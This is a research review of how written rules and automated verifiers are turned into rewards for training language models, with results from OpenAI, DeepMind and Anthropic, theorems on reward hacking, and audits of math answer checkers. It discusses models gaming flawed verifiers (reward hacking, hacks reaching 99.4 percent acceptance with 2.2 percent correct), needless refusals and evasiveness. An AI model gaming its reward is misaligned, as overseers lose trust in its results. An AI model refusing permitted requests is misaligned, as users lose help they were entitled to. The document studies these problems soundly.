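Mu and colleagues compared three models: one trained only for helpfulness, one also trained on the corrected human safety data, and one trained with the rules. Researchers from the team judged the responses without knowing which model each came from. They labeled 283 of the prompts as requiring an answer and 70 as requiring a hard refusal.

| Training | Responses that were not unsafe | Safe prompts not refused |
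|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The paper combines the two columns in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for human data and 95.8 for helpfulness only. The rules' lead over human data is much larger than the reported standard errors, but their 1.3-point lead over helpfulness only could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8. A harder test gives better evidence that the rules improved safety. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 passed 85.7 percent of the helpfulness-only model's responses and 95.2 percent of those from the model trained with rules.

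Llama Guard passed even more of the human-data model's responses, 98.8 percent. In the human evaluation, the model trained with the rules gave unsafe responses 2.7 percentage points more often than the human-data model but refused needlessly 12.3 points less often. Whether the rules are better than human data therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is. If safe and unsafe prompts were equally common, the rules would be better only if an unsafe response were less than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. Safe prompts are presumably far more common in practice, which would favor the rules. The human data was also just one data set, already known to cause refusals, and a better-balanced one might have done better.

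In OpenAI's automated evaluation, the model trained with rules scored 94.0 percent on avoiding unsafe responses and 95.0 percent on avoiding over-refusal. This evaluation partly overlaps with the training signal because both judge responses with the same propositions. But the evaluation used new prompts, and it converts each proposition's probability to a yes or no instead of using the fitted weights. If the grader misclassifies a type of lecture as a polite refusal, the lecture could be rewarded in training and then counted as a success in testing. The human evaluation and the public classifiers reduce this risk for the safety and over-refusal results, but the paper reports no such check for refusal style. A smaller model trained with the rules produced the ideal style in 76.7 percent of hard refusals, compared with 93.8 percent for one trained with human data.

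### How good the grader has to be

The team labeled 518 responses by hand to test the grader. Its average accuracy across the statements depended heavily on its size:

| Grader | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
| Large | 93.6% |

The large grader was comparable in size to GPT-4. The smallest grader was less accurate than a coin toss. Because the team tuned the grader's instructions by hand on this data set, accuracy on new responses may be lower.

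Accuracy varied widely between statements, which the averages don't show. The large grader recognized threatening language 99.6 percent of the time, but was right only 82.9 percent of the time about whether a response fully and accurately answered the request. Larger graders were not always more accurate. The small grader was right 94.4 percent of the time about whether a response stated an inability to comply, the medium one only 29.1 percent, and the large one 98.3 percent. A developer who replaces the grader therefore has to test every statement again, even if the rules stay the same.

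Fitted weights can make up for some of these errors. If a grader is wrong about a statement 90 percent of the time, a weight with the opposite sign can still make its answers useful. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 5.2 percent of comparisons for hard refusals, but in 32.7 percent for prompts that called for an answer. With the large grader, both figures were below 2 percent. In training runs, larger graders also led to fewer needless refusals, while safety stayed about the same.

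### Three response types, three sets of features

Even within this one area of safety, the team needed different features for each response type. It used 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. Five in each set are the class probabilities, and the rest are individual statements. Many statements appear in more than one set, but they count differently:

| Statement about the response | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
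|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | In no class |
| States an inability to comply | Required | Desired | In no class |
| Fully answers the request | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |
| Criticizes the user | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | In no class |
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |

A suggestion to see a counselor thus lowers the quality of one refusal and is necessary in another. The grader can correctly detect the suggestion and still apply the wrong rule if the prompt was put in the wrong category. An automatic labeler categorized the training prompts. It agreed with human labels on 85 percent of the prompts it marked for compliance, 90 percent of those for hard refusal and 96 percent of those for soft refusal.

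Mu and colleagues doubted that the method would suit more subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay, where explicit rules are harder to define. They suggested combining rules for instructions such as "Don't use slang" with human preferences for overall coherence. The compliance rules already work similarly. They penalize refusals and other easily detected faults, while the learned reward model does much of the scoring for quality.

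### Sparrow and the rules that people judged

Two years earlier, DeepMind had trained a chatbot on written rules, with people doing the job of OpenAI's grader. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the chatbot, Sparrow, which answers factual questions with the help of web searches. Sparrow had 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening." Raters saw one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it had.

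A model trained on these judgments estimates the probability that a conversation violates a given rule. Sparrow's reward combined this model's average score over the rules with a learned score for how much people preferred the response. In the final evaluation, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. Mu and colleagues report that Sparrow used more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations, compared with the 518 responses they themselves labeled.

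Glaese and colleagues also tested whether so many rules were necessary. They had raters judge the same conversations by the specific rules and by one general rule against harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.53 on whether a response broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one. The specific rules also allowed better use of data. When shown one violating and one harmless conversation, a classifier that received the text of each rule identified the violating one 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a classifier that predicted only whether a conversation was unsafe.

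But the list of specific rules had gaps. When raters tried to break the general rule, at least 19 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. A rule that scores one response at a time also can't detect a slight tendency that shows up only across many responses. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, yet reinforcement learning raised its bias score from 0.06 to 0.10 on a test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always favoring the stereotype.

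### One broad principle instead of many rules

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, can use much broader instructions. A language model reads two responses and chooses the one that better fits a written principle. These choices then train a reward model. Mu and colleagues objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" gives the AI too much discretion over what counts as harmful.

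Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how much discretion a model can handle. One reward model learned from principles that discouraged five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. Another learned from nine phrasings of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity. Both trained on the same questions and response pairs, so only the principles differed.

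The specific principles worked somewhat better on the traits they named. The general principles came close on some traits, but on an AI's insistence on its own identity they led to the harmless choice only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. But the general principles did better than the specific ones on ordinary harmful content, and with a wider range of questions they also did better than a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

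The reward model using the general principles detected the traits effectively at 175 billion parameters, the largest size, but not at 52 billion. OpenAI's specific statements also needed a large grader, so breaking a policy into small questions still left the results dependent on the model answering them. In reinforcement learning, a model trained on the general principles alone became evasive after about 250 steps. Adding human data on helpfulness prevented this.

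Sparrow's results and Anthropic's are compatible. Specific rules make it easier for judges to agree and for developers to control a particular behavior, while a general principle can cover cases that nobody listed. But a general principle depends on the model's interpretation, which Kundu and colleagues call "a potentially huge problem" because that interpretation depends on the training text and will vary with culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before deployment.

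### What OpenAI has published since

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* described a different use of written policies. Earlier methods used the policies to produce labels or rewards, and the model being trained never saw the text. For its o-series reasoning models, OpenAI generated example responses with the relevant policy in the prompt, so that the reasoning referred to it. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the examples, which taught the model to recall the policy by itself. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, a reward model with access to the policy scored the responses.

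For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the target as well. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that deciding between refusal and compliance puts too much weight on how the user phrases a request. In their example, the older model o3 refused a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but gave full details when a differently worded prompt asked for the same information. The new method judges the response instead, with the reward

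r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the written policy for that category of prompt, each between 0 and 1. Offering safe alternatives counts as helpful. Suppose dangerous instructions score h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. In the 2024 sum, a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh the rules, whereas in this product a complete violation always gets zero.

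The 2024 rules required an ideal hard refusal to contain no additional content, so an offer of alternatives counted against it. In the 2025 evaluation, a bare refusal gets the lowest grade for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in models that otherwise had the same training. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of responses safe for the model trained with the newer approach, and 87 percent for the model trained on refusals. They found the newer approach's response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other model's in 30 percent. Automated grading, however, showed a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests for illicit help. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (December 2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for its predecessors.

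OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that an instruction to "be helpful and safe" would leave people no way to debate where the boundaries lie. It also says that different behaviors often need different training techniques, and that not everything important will reduce to explicit rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a broader approach, in which an OpenAI team rewarded good traits in realistic scenarios and found that the good behavior spread to other areas.

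*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec on 596 prompts. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. The grader was more accurate when it received a short rubric for each prompt along with the full Model Spec, although the Model Spec alone should in theory have been enough.

### What a single case can show

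The 2024 experiment shows that a team could turn a written policy into a reward and get a model that largely followed it, without a large set of human labels. We can't tell from this experiment how often the method would work elsewhere, because OpenAI wrote the policy, built the grader and judged the results itself, and the policy was simplified and covered four kinds of content.

The counts of 20, 23 and 18 statements also make this case look like stronger evidence for task-specific rules than it is. They depend on how finely the team divided its policy, and another team might have used fewer. The runs with hand-set weights applied the same five class weights to all three response types, but the statements defining each class still differed by type, so those runs don't measure how much worse a fully shared rule would have been. The stronger evidence is that the policy treats the same sentence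 as a fault in one refusal and a requirement in another. A reward that can't distinguish the two situations will get one of them wrong, however accurate its grader is.

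## What theory says about fixed rules and about one rule for every task

OpenAI's safety rules counted a sentence as a fault in one refusal and required the same sentence in another, although one content policy covered both. A general argument suggests that such conflicts are common and that no single rule can be both precise and suited to every task. Several mathematical results also describe conditions under which training on a fixed rule goes wrong. Most of them show that this could happen but give little indication of how often it does.

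### The specificity problem

The argument has four steps:

1. A program can apply a rule reliably only if the rule settles in advance which responses pass.
2. The details that settle this differ from task to task.
3. A rule that contains the details for one task misjudges responses to many other tasks, or doesn't apply to them at all.
4. A rule that leaves the details out covers more tasks, but whoever applies it has to supply them.

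The argument depends mostly on step 2. Tasks differ in what counts as the same answer. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same probability, but only the first is right if the exercise says to write a fraction. Tasks also differ in how many right answers they have. A multiplication has one correct result, a sorting task has thousands of correct programs, and a letter of condolence has no reference answer. Good qualities such as completeness and brevity also conflict, and which matters more depends on the task. A summary of a contract should keep every exception even if that makes it long, but a headline should leave them all out.

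*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives some support for step 2. It found that a verifier's tendency to reject good responses or accept bad ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its broad type.

A developer could get around step 3 by joining many rules with a switch that, for example, compares answers if the prompt is mathematics and runs tests if it is code. This is formally one rule, but people still have to write every branch, and something has to choose the right branch for each prompt. OpenAI's automatic labeler, which chose among three response types, sometimes chose the wrong one.

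Step 4 shows that a broad rule leaves the decision to the judge instead of the rule's author. This doesn't mean that broad rules work badly, since a judge who knows the subject may decide well.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in all circumstances, but no real contract does. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" looks complete but omits exceptions the parties presumably intend, such as no delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop and no payment if the peas are rotten.

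Some gaps in contracts arise because people can't foresee every case, or because writing them all down would take too much work. Others arise because no court could verify the condition, which corresponds to a reward that developers don't know how to compute. Parties also leave gaps on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate once they know more, much as Logic-RL rewrote its format rule whenever the policy found a way around it. Or they may expect a court or other third party to fill the gap when a dispute arises. A judge model deciding whether "the explanation is clear" plays a similar role.

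*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison with contracts to language models. A complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every pair of prompt and response, but nobody can list every pair or fully translate human values into rewards.

The comparison with contracts explains why gaps are normal, but not how much harm they do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argue that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply the missing terms. A program that compares strings can't draw on law or culture, but a language model acting as judge has learned some of both from its training text, which is a reason to expect broad rules to work better with capable judges.

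### Why adding up many rules doesn't settle it

One way to address the specificity problem is to write many narrow rules, score every response on all of them and add the scores. The developer then has to choose a weight for each rule, and no set of weights suits every task.

Suppose two summaries get these scores from one check for completeness and another for brevity:

| | Completeness | Brevity | Sum | Sum if completeness runs from 0 to 10 |
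|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| Summary B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

B wins if both checks use a scale from 0 to 1. If the completeness check gives the same judgments on a scale from 0 to 10, A wins, although neither summary has changed. A wins whenever completeness has more than 1.5 times the weight of brevity. A should win for a contract but not for a news alert, so any fixed pair of weights picks the wrong summary for one of the two tasks.

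A weighted sum of rewards also hides which qualities earned the score. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that GRPO can't distinguish two responses whose rewards have the same weighted sum. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem objective compression. When many qualities are reduced to one number, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and training tends to favor whichever is easier to produce.

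The effect of a rule's scale depends on how the developer uses the rule in training. GRPO cancels the scale when the rule is the only reward. If the developer adds the rule's score to a learned reward model's score, as OpenAI did, the scale determines how much higher the learned score must be to outweigh a violation. Standardizing the totals afterward doesn't change which response scores higher.

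Scale matters even for a single reward in the usual objective for training on a learned reward model, which is

average reward − β × drift from the reference model

Multiplying the reward by ten here has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty β by ten. GRPO avoids this by standardizing the reward before using it.

But standardization can also enlarge a reward that the developer meant to keep small. If four responses are all wrong and one earns a format bonus of 0.01, the rewards are 0.01, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO gives the formatted response an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it were the only correct one. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect in agents that received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. The training software standardized up to 200 steps together, so a single step could get an advantage as high as √199,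 or about 14. The measured advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, however small the coefficient on the extra reward was.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes to standardize each reward separately before adding them. With two responses and two rules worth a point each, GRPO gives the responses advantages of 1 and −1 whether one passes one more rule than the other or two more. Under GDPO, the sums are 1 and −1 for one more rule and 2 and −2 for two more, and a final rescaling across the whole batch preserves this difference. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn symbolic music into programs, uses the method because rewards that vary more can otherwise dominate regardless of their intended weights. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that when one reward falls as another rises, their sum hardly varies, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation turns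 noise into large advantages.

Standardizing each score separately puts them all on the same scale, but the developer still has to decide how much each one matters for each task. Length scores of 0.50 and 0.51, for example, would become −1 and 1, as far apart as the scores for a wrong answer and a right one.

### Rules that are safe to optimize

If no rule captures everything, a developer might settle for one that never makes things worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea by calling a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If the pair is unhackable, raising the proxy (the reward used in training) can never lower the intended reward.

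Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable. One that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable, depending on how large the differences are. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

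These robots either clean a room or don't, but a language model draws its responses at random, which makes safety much harder to achieve. Suppose the designer values a correct, well-explained answer at 1, a correct but sloppy one at 0.5 and a wrong one at 0, while the verifier gives them 1, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives sloppy answers has an average verifier reward of 1 and an average intended reward of 0.5. A policy that explains well 90 percent of the time and is wrong 10 percent of the time averages 0.9 on both. The sloppy policy gets the higher verifier reward even though the designer prefers the other policy and the verifier never rewards a wrong answer.

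Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Their theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a set of policies that includes at least one policy together with every small change to it. Under these assumptions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the intended reward does or give them all the same value.

The proof is simplest for a single response to a single prompt. A policy is then a list of probabilities, one for each possible response, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities. The average for each reward therefore rises fastest in one fixed direction. Unless two rewards share the same direction, or one of them is constant, some small change to the policy raises one average and lowers the other. For longer tasks, the same argument uses counts of how often the policy takes each action in each situation instead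 of the probabilities. The conflict remains even among policies that score nearly the maximum under the proxy, because small changes in every direction are possible within that set too.

A useful proxy can be unhackable if only finitely many policies are possible. In the example of sloppy answers, a policy that always gives the same kind of answer can't exploit the verifier, because the verifier never ranks the three kinds in the wrong order. A second theorem states that for a finite set of policies there is always some useful proxy that differs from the intended reward and is still unhackable. One way to find it is to gradually change the intended reward toward one that reverses the order of two policies, and to stop when the two tie, just before the order reverses. The tie is harmless because the proxy still doesn't prefer the worse policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026)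 found that the theorem needs an extra condition, which rules out sets where every policy behaves like some mixture of the same two.

A language model doesn't strictly meet the condition of the first theorem. It has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't make every small change to their probabilities independently. But a rule is still hackable if it ranks any two reachable policies in the wrong order, and a model can easily reach both policies in the example.

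Under the theorem, any rule, narrow or broad, is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the designer would. A single reversal of the designer's ranking makes a rule hackable, however small or large the designer's loss. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Rules that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study how much damage an incomplete proxy can do. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one eventually lowers another.

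Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the others are harder to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below 0:

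| Stage | Each attribute in the proxy | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As the proxy rises, the total value rises at first, then falls below where it started. A developer who stopped checking before the fall would conclude that the proxy works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Their main theorem assumes that moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns. Under this assumption, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any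 fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level.

Some of this resembles what developers report. R1-Zero mixed languages, and the Tülu model's chat quality fell after training on countable constraints. But the theorem applies only when improving on one criterion means doing worse on another. A response can be both correct and polite, so omitting politeness from a mathematics reward needn't make responses rude. Length limits do create a trade-off, because words that satisfy one criterion leave less room for others.

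One remedy based on the model is to prevent the system from changing the omitted attributes, which is hard if nobody has listed them. Another is to update the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that these updates guarantee improvement until the leading attributes matter equally, provided the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates.

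*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) concludes that, under certain conditions, nearly any fixed objective that judges only outcomes would lead a far more capable system to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful. The paper assumes an agent that knows its environment and picks the best possible policy for its objective, whereas an algorithm like GRPO changes an existing model in small steps.

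### Random errors and the number J

A verifier can also have the right target but make mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked how many mistakes training can tolerate. In their model, the verifier errs at random. It rewards an incorrect response with one fixed probability, the false-positive rate (FPR), and rejects a correct one with another, the false-negative rate (FNR).

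A correct response then earns 1 − FNR on average, and an incorrect one earns FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the response has J = 0. If J is negative, the verifier rewards wrong answers more often than right ones.

Recall, the share of correct responses that a verifier accepts, is 1 − FNR. A realistic recall for a program that checks mathematics is 0.86. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, J = 1 − 0.01 − 0.14 = 0.85. On general science questions, a realistic recall for the same kind of program is 0.47, which gives J = 1 − 0.01 − 0.53 = 0.46 at the same false-positive rate. The second verifier rejects more than half of all correct answers, but its J is still well above zero.

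GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so the average advantage is J/σ higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones. If the policy solves a problem half the time, this gap is 2 with a perfect verifier, about 1.71 with the first of these verifiers and 1.08 with the second. Training on that problem would initially run at 86 percent of the perfect verifier's speed with the first and 54 percent with the second.

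In the simplest version of the model, the probability p of an incorrect response changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. So p falls toward 0 if J is positive, stays put if J is 0 and rises toward 1 if J is negative. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate": random errors slow learning without changing where it ends.

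This is consistent with the theorem on hackable rewards. Under random errors, the average reward is FPR + J × (probability of a correct response). When J is positive, this average ranks all policies for that problem exactly as the intended reward does, so raising it can't lower the intended reward.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the results of the unit tests at random. The model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems beforehand. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

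| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes near J = 0, as predicted. The noisy runs were still behind the clean ones when the experiment stopped, so it doesn't show that they would eventually catch up. A developer with a fixed budget would get a worse model from slower learning.

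Although the two runs had the same J of 0.3, false positives did more damage. Rad and colleagues say that their theory supports this and cite its prediction for late in training, but that prediction implies the opposite, since errors should die out faster when there are no false negatives. The explanation probably lies earlier in training. At a success rate of 12.8 percent, their formula gives a gap between correct and incorrect responses that is 2.3 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives. In groups of eight, the size they used, the gap is still about a quarter larger. On hard problems, a reward that only correct answers receive, even if rarely, is more informative than one that most wrong answers also receive.

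### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

A policy can learn to exploit most real verifier errors because they depend on some feature of the response, which random errors don't. For example, if the policy learns to list many possible answers, the false-positive rate of the verifier that searches for "0.5" rises and J falls.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze training with a verifier that accepts some wrong responses. They divide responses into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier rejects, and hacks, which are wrong ones that it always accepts. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response, and that training follows the exact average gradient without sampling noise. Under these assumptions, the average reward can rise while the share of correct responses falls. For example, if the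 verifier accepts 50 percent of responses and 30 percent of those are hacks, 35 percent of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 70 percent and the share of hacks among accepted responses rises to 55 percent, only 31.5 percent of all responses are correct.

Whether the hacked share q grows depends on the sign of

leakage + q × (distance between hacks and correct responses)²

The distance measures how much the parameter changes that make hacks more likely differ from those that make correct responses more likely. This term is never negative, and it grows with q because the policy gets more of its reward from hacks as they become more common. Leakage can be negative, but it is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses.

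The simplest case has one response of each kind, and training adjusts a separate parameter for each response. The leakage is then −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the hacked share grows only if 2q − 1 is positive, meaning hacks already make up more than half of the accepted responses. Language models share parameters between responses, so hacks can also spread from a smaller share. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations with shared features, correctness improved when hacks started at 10 percent of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they started at 30 percent, and fell throughout when they started at 50 percent.

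They also trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from a mixture of 30 percent correct responses, 30 percent incorrect responses that the verifier accepted, and 40 percent rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

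This result shows that a positive J does not guarantee that training will preserve correctness. In the initial mixture, the verifier accepted 30 of every 70 wrong responses, and J was about 0.57. By the end, it accepted nearly all of them, and correctness had collapsed even though J was still positive, at about 0.006. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change over time, but their result still requires all wrong responses to have the same chance of being accepted at any given moment.

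Natural errors may be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on programming problems with weak unit tests. The share of wrongly accepted programs shrank in one family, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, but stayed flat in the other two, even in a run twice as long.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record can reliably detect hacks if the record contains only prompts, responses, verifier rewards and quantities computed from them. The proof compares two cases with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are hacks. Training uses only the verifier's rewards, so it produces the same record in both cases, and any detector would flag hacks equally often in each. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on this record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct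 responses.

This result doesn't apply to a person who reads the responses, because they have their own knowledge of what is correct. In the digit task, checking a quarter of the accepted responses against the true answer and training the model away from the hacks found this way raised correctness to 95.2 percent, while checking all the accepted responses raised it to 97.2 percent.

### How likely a policy is to find a flaw

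None of these theorems estimates how likely a real policy is to find a particular flaw. Skalse and colleagues count a reward as hackable even if the policies that exploit it would never arise in training. They suggest that future work weight each reversal by the chance of encountering it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system eventually optimizes the proxy completely. In the digit experiment, the hacks were common from the start because the researchers had put them there.

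A rough calculation shows how much this chance can vary between two rules that are equally hackable by the formal definition. A run of 1,700 steps with 512 responses per step produces about 870,000 responses. If the starting policy triggers one rule's flaw once in 100,000 responses, the run should contain about nine examples even if training never reinforces the flaw. If it triggers the other rule's flaw once in 10 million responses, the chance of seeing that flaw at all is only about 8 percent.

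Task difficulty also matters. A flaw is most dangerous on problems that the policy can't yet solve honestly, because GRPO reinforces a rewarded response most strongly when the rest of its group fails. The starting rate also changes as the policy learns, since a habit that earns reward on one kind of prompt can spread to others. Two developers who use the same rule can face very different risks, depending on the model they start with and the problems they give it.

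## Audits of checkers on responses whose correctness is known

During training, the policy and its rewards change together, which makes it hard to tell how often a checker is wrong. An audit avoids this problem by using a fixed set of responses. The auditors collect the responses, determine independently which are correct, run the checker on all of them and count its mistakes.

Most audits report recall together with precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct. Suppose 600 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the checker accepts 516 of them along with 5 incorrect ones. Its recall is 516/600, or 86 percent, and its precision is 516/521, or about 99 percent.

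### Mathematics checkers that reject correct answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues audited three widely used programs that compare mathematical answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. GPT-4o then judged whether each final answer matched the reference answer. Two people independently labeled 1,000 of the responses, and their labels nearly always agreed with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The audit treated the reference answers as correct, so it couldn't detect errors in them.

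The table gives each checker's recall on responses from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The last column comes from a separate test on questions in physics, finance and other fields.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

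Precision was about 99 percent or higher on all four mathematics sets, so the checkers rarely accepted a wrong answer. The average recall of 86 percent that Huang and colleagues emphasize is for the VERL checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers also interpret mathematical notation, and their recall averages 92 and 93 percent.

One rejected answer gave the number of ways to choose four of n points as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, where the key used the binomial coefficient for the same quantity. Another gave an angle as 45° instead of π/4. Recall was lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only those models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

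Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined only responses that a checker had rejected. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed the check. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these (38.5 percent) were correct, and a manual review of 200 supported all but one. The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The 87,000 are about 9 percent of the roughly one million responses generated, which implies a recall of around 90 percent, close to what Huang and colleagues measured. The most common causes of these mistaken rejections were words in the answer, formatting and differences in notation.

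Xu and colleagues also compared the checker's verdicts with the language models' verdicts during training on hard problems. Early on, the checker marked every response wrong for about half the prompts, while the language models did so for only 35 percent. The checker's errors therefore left GRPO with no training signal on about 15 percent of the prompts.

Both audits depend on language models for the right verdicts. Esther Xin avoided this in *Where the Verifier Fails* by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a period at the end. Any rejection of a rewritten answer must therefore be a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. Two of them were configurations of the same library, math-verify, yet they disagreed on 49.9 percent of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. Knowing which library a paper used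 is therefore not enough to determine which answers earned the reward.

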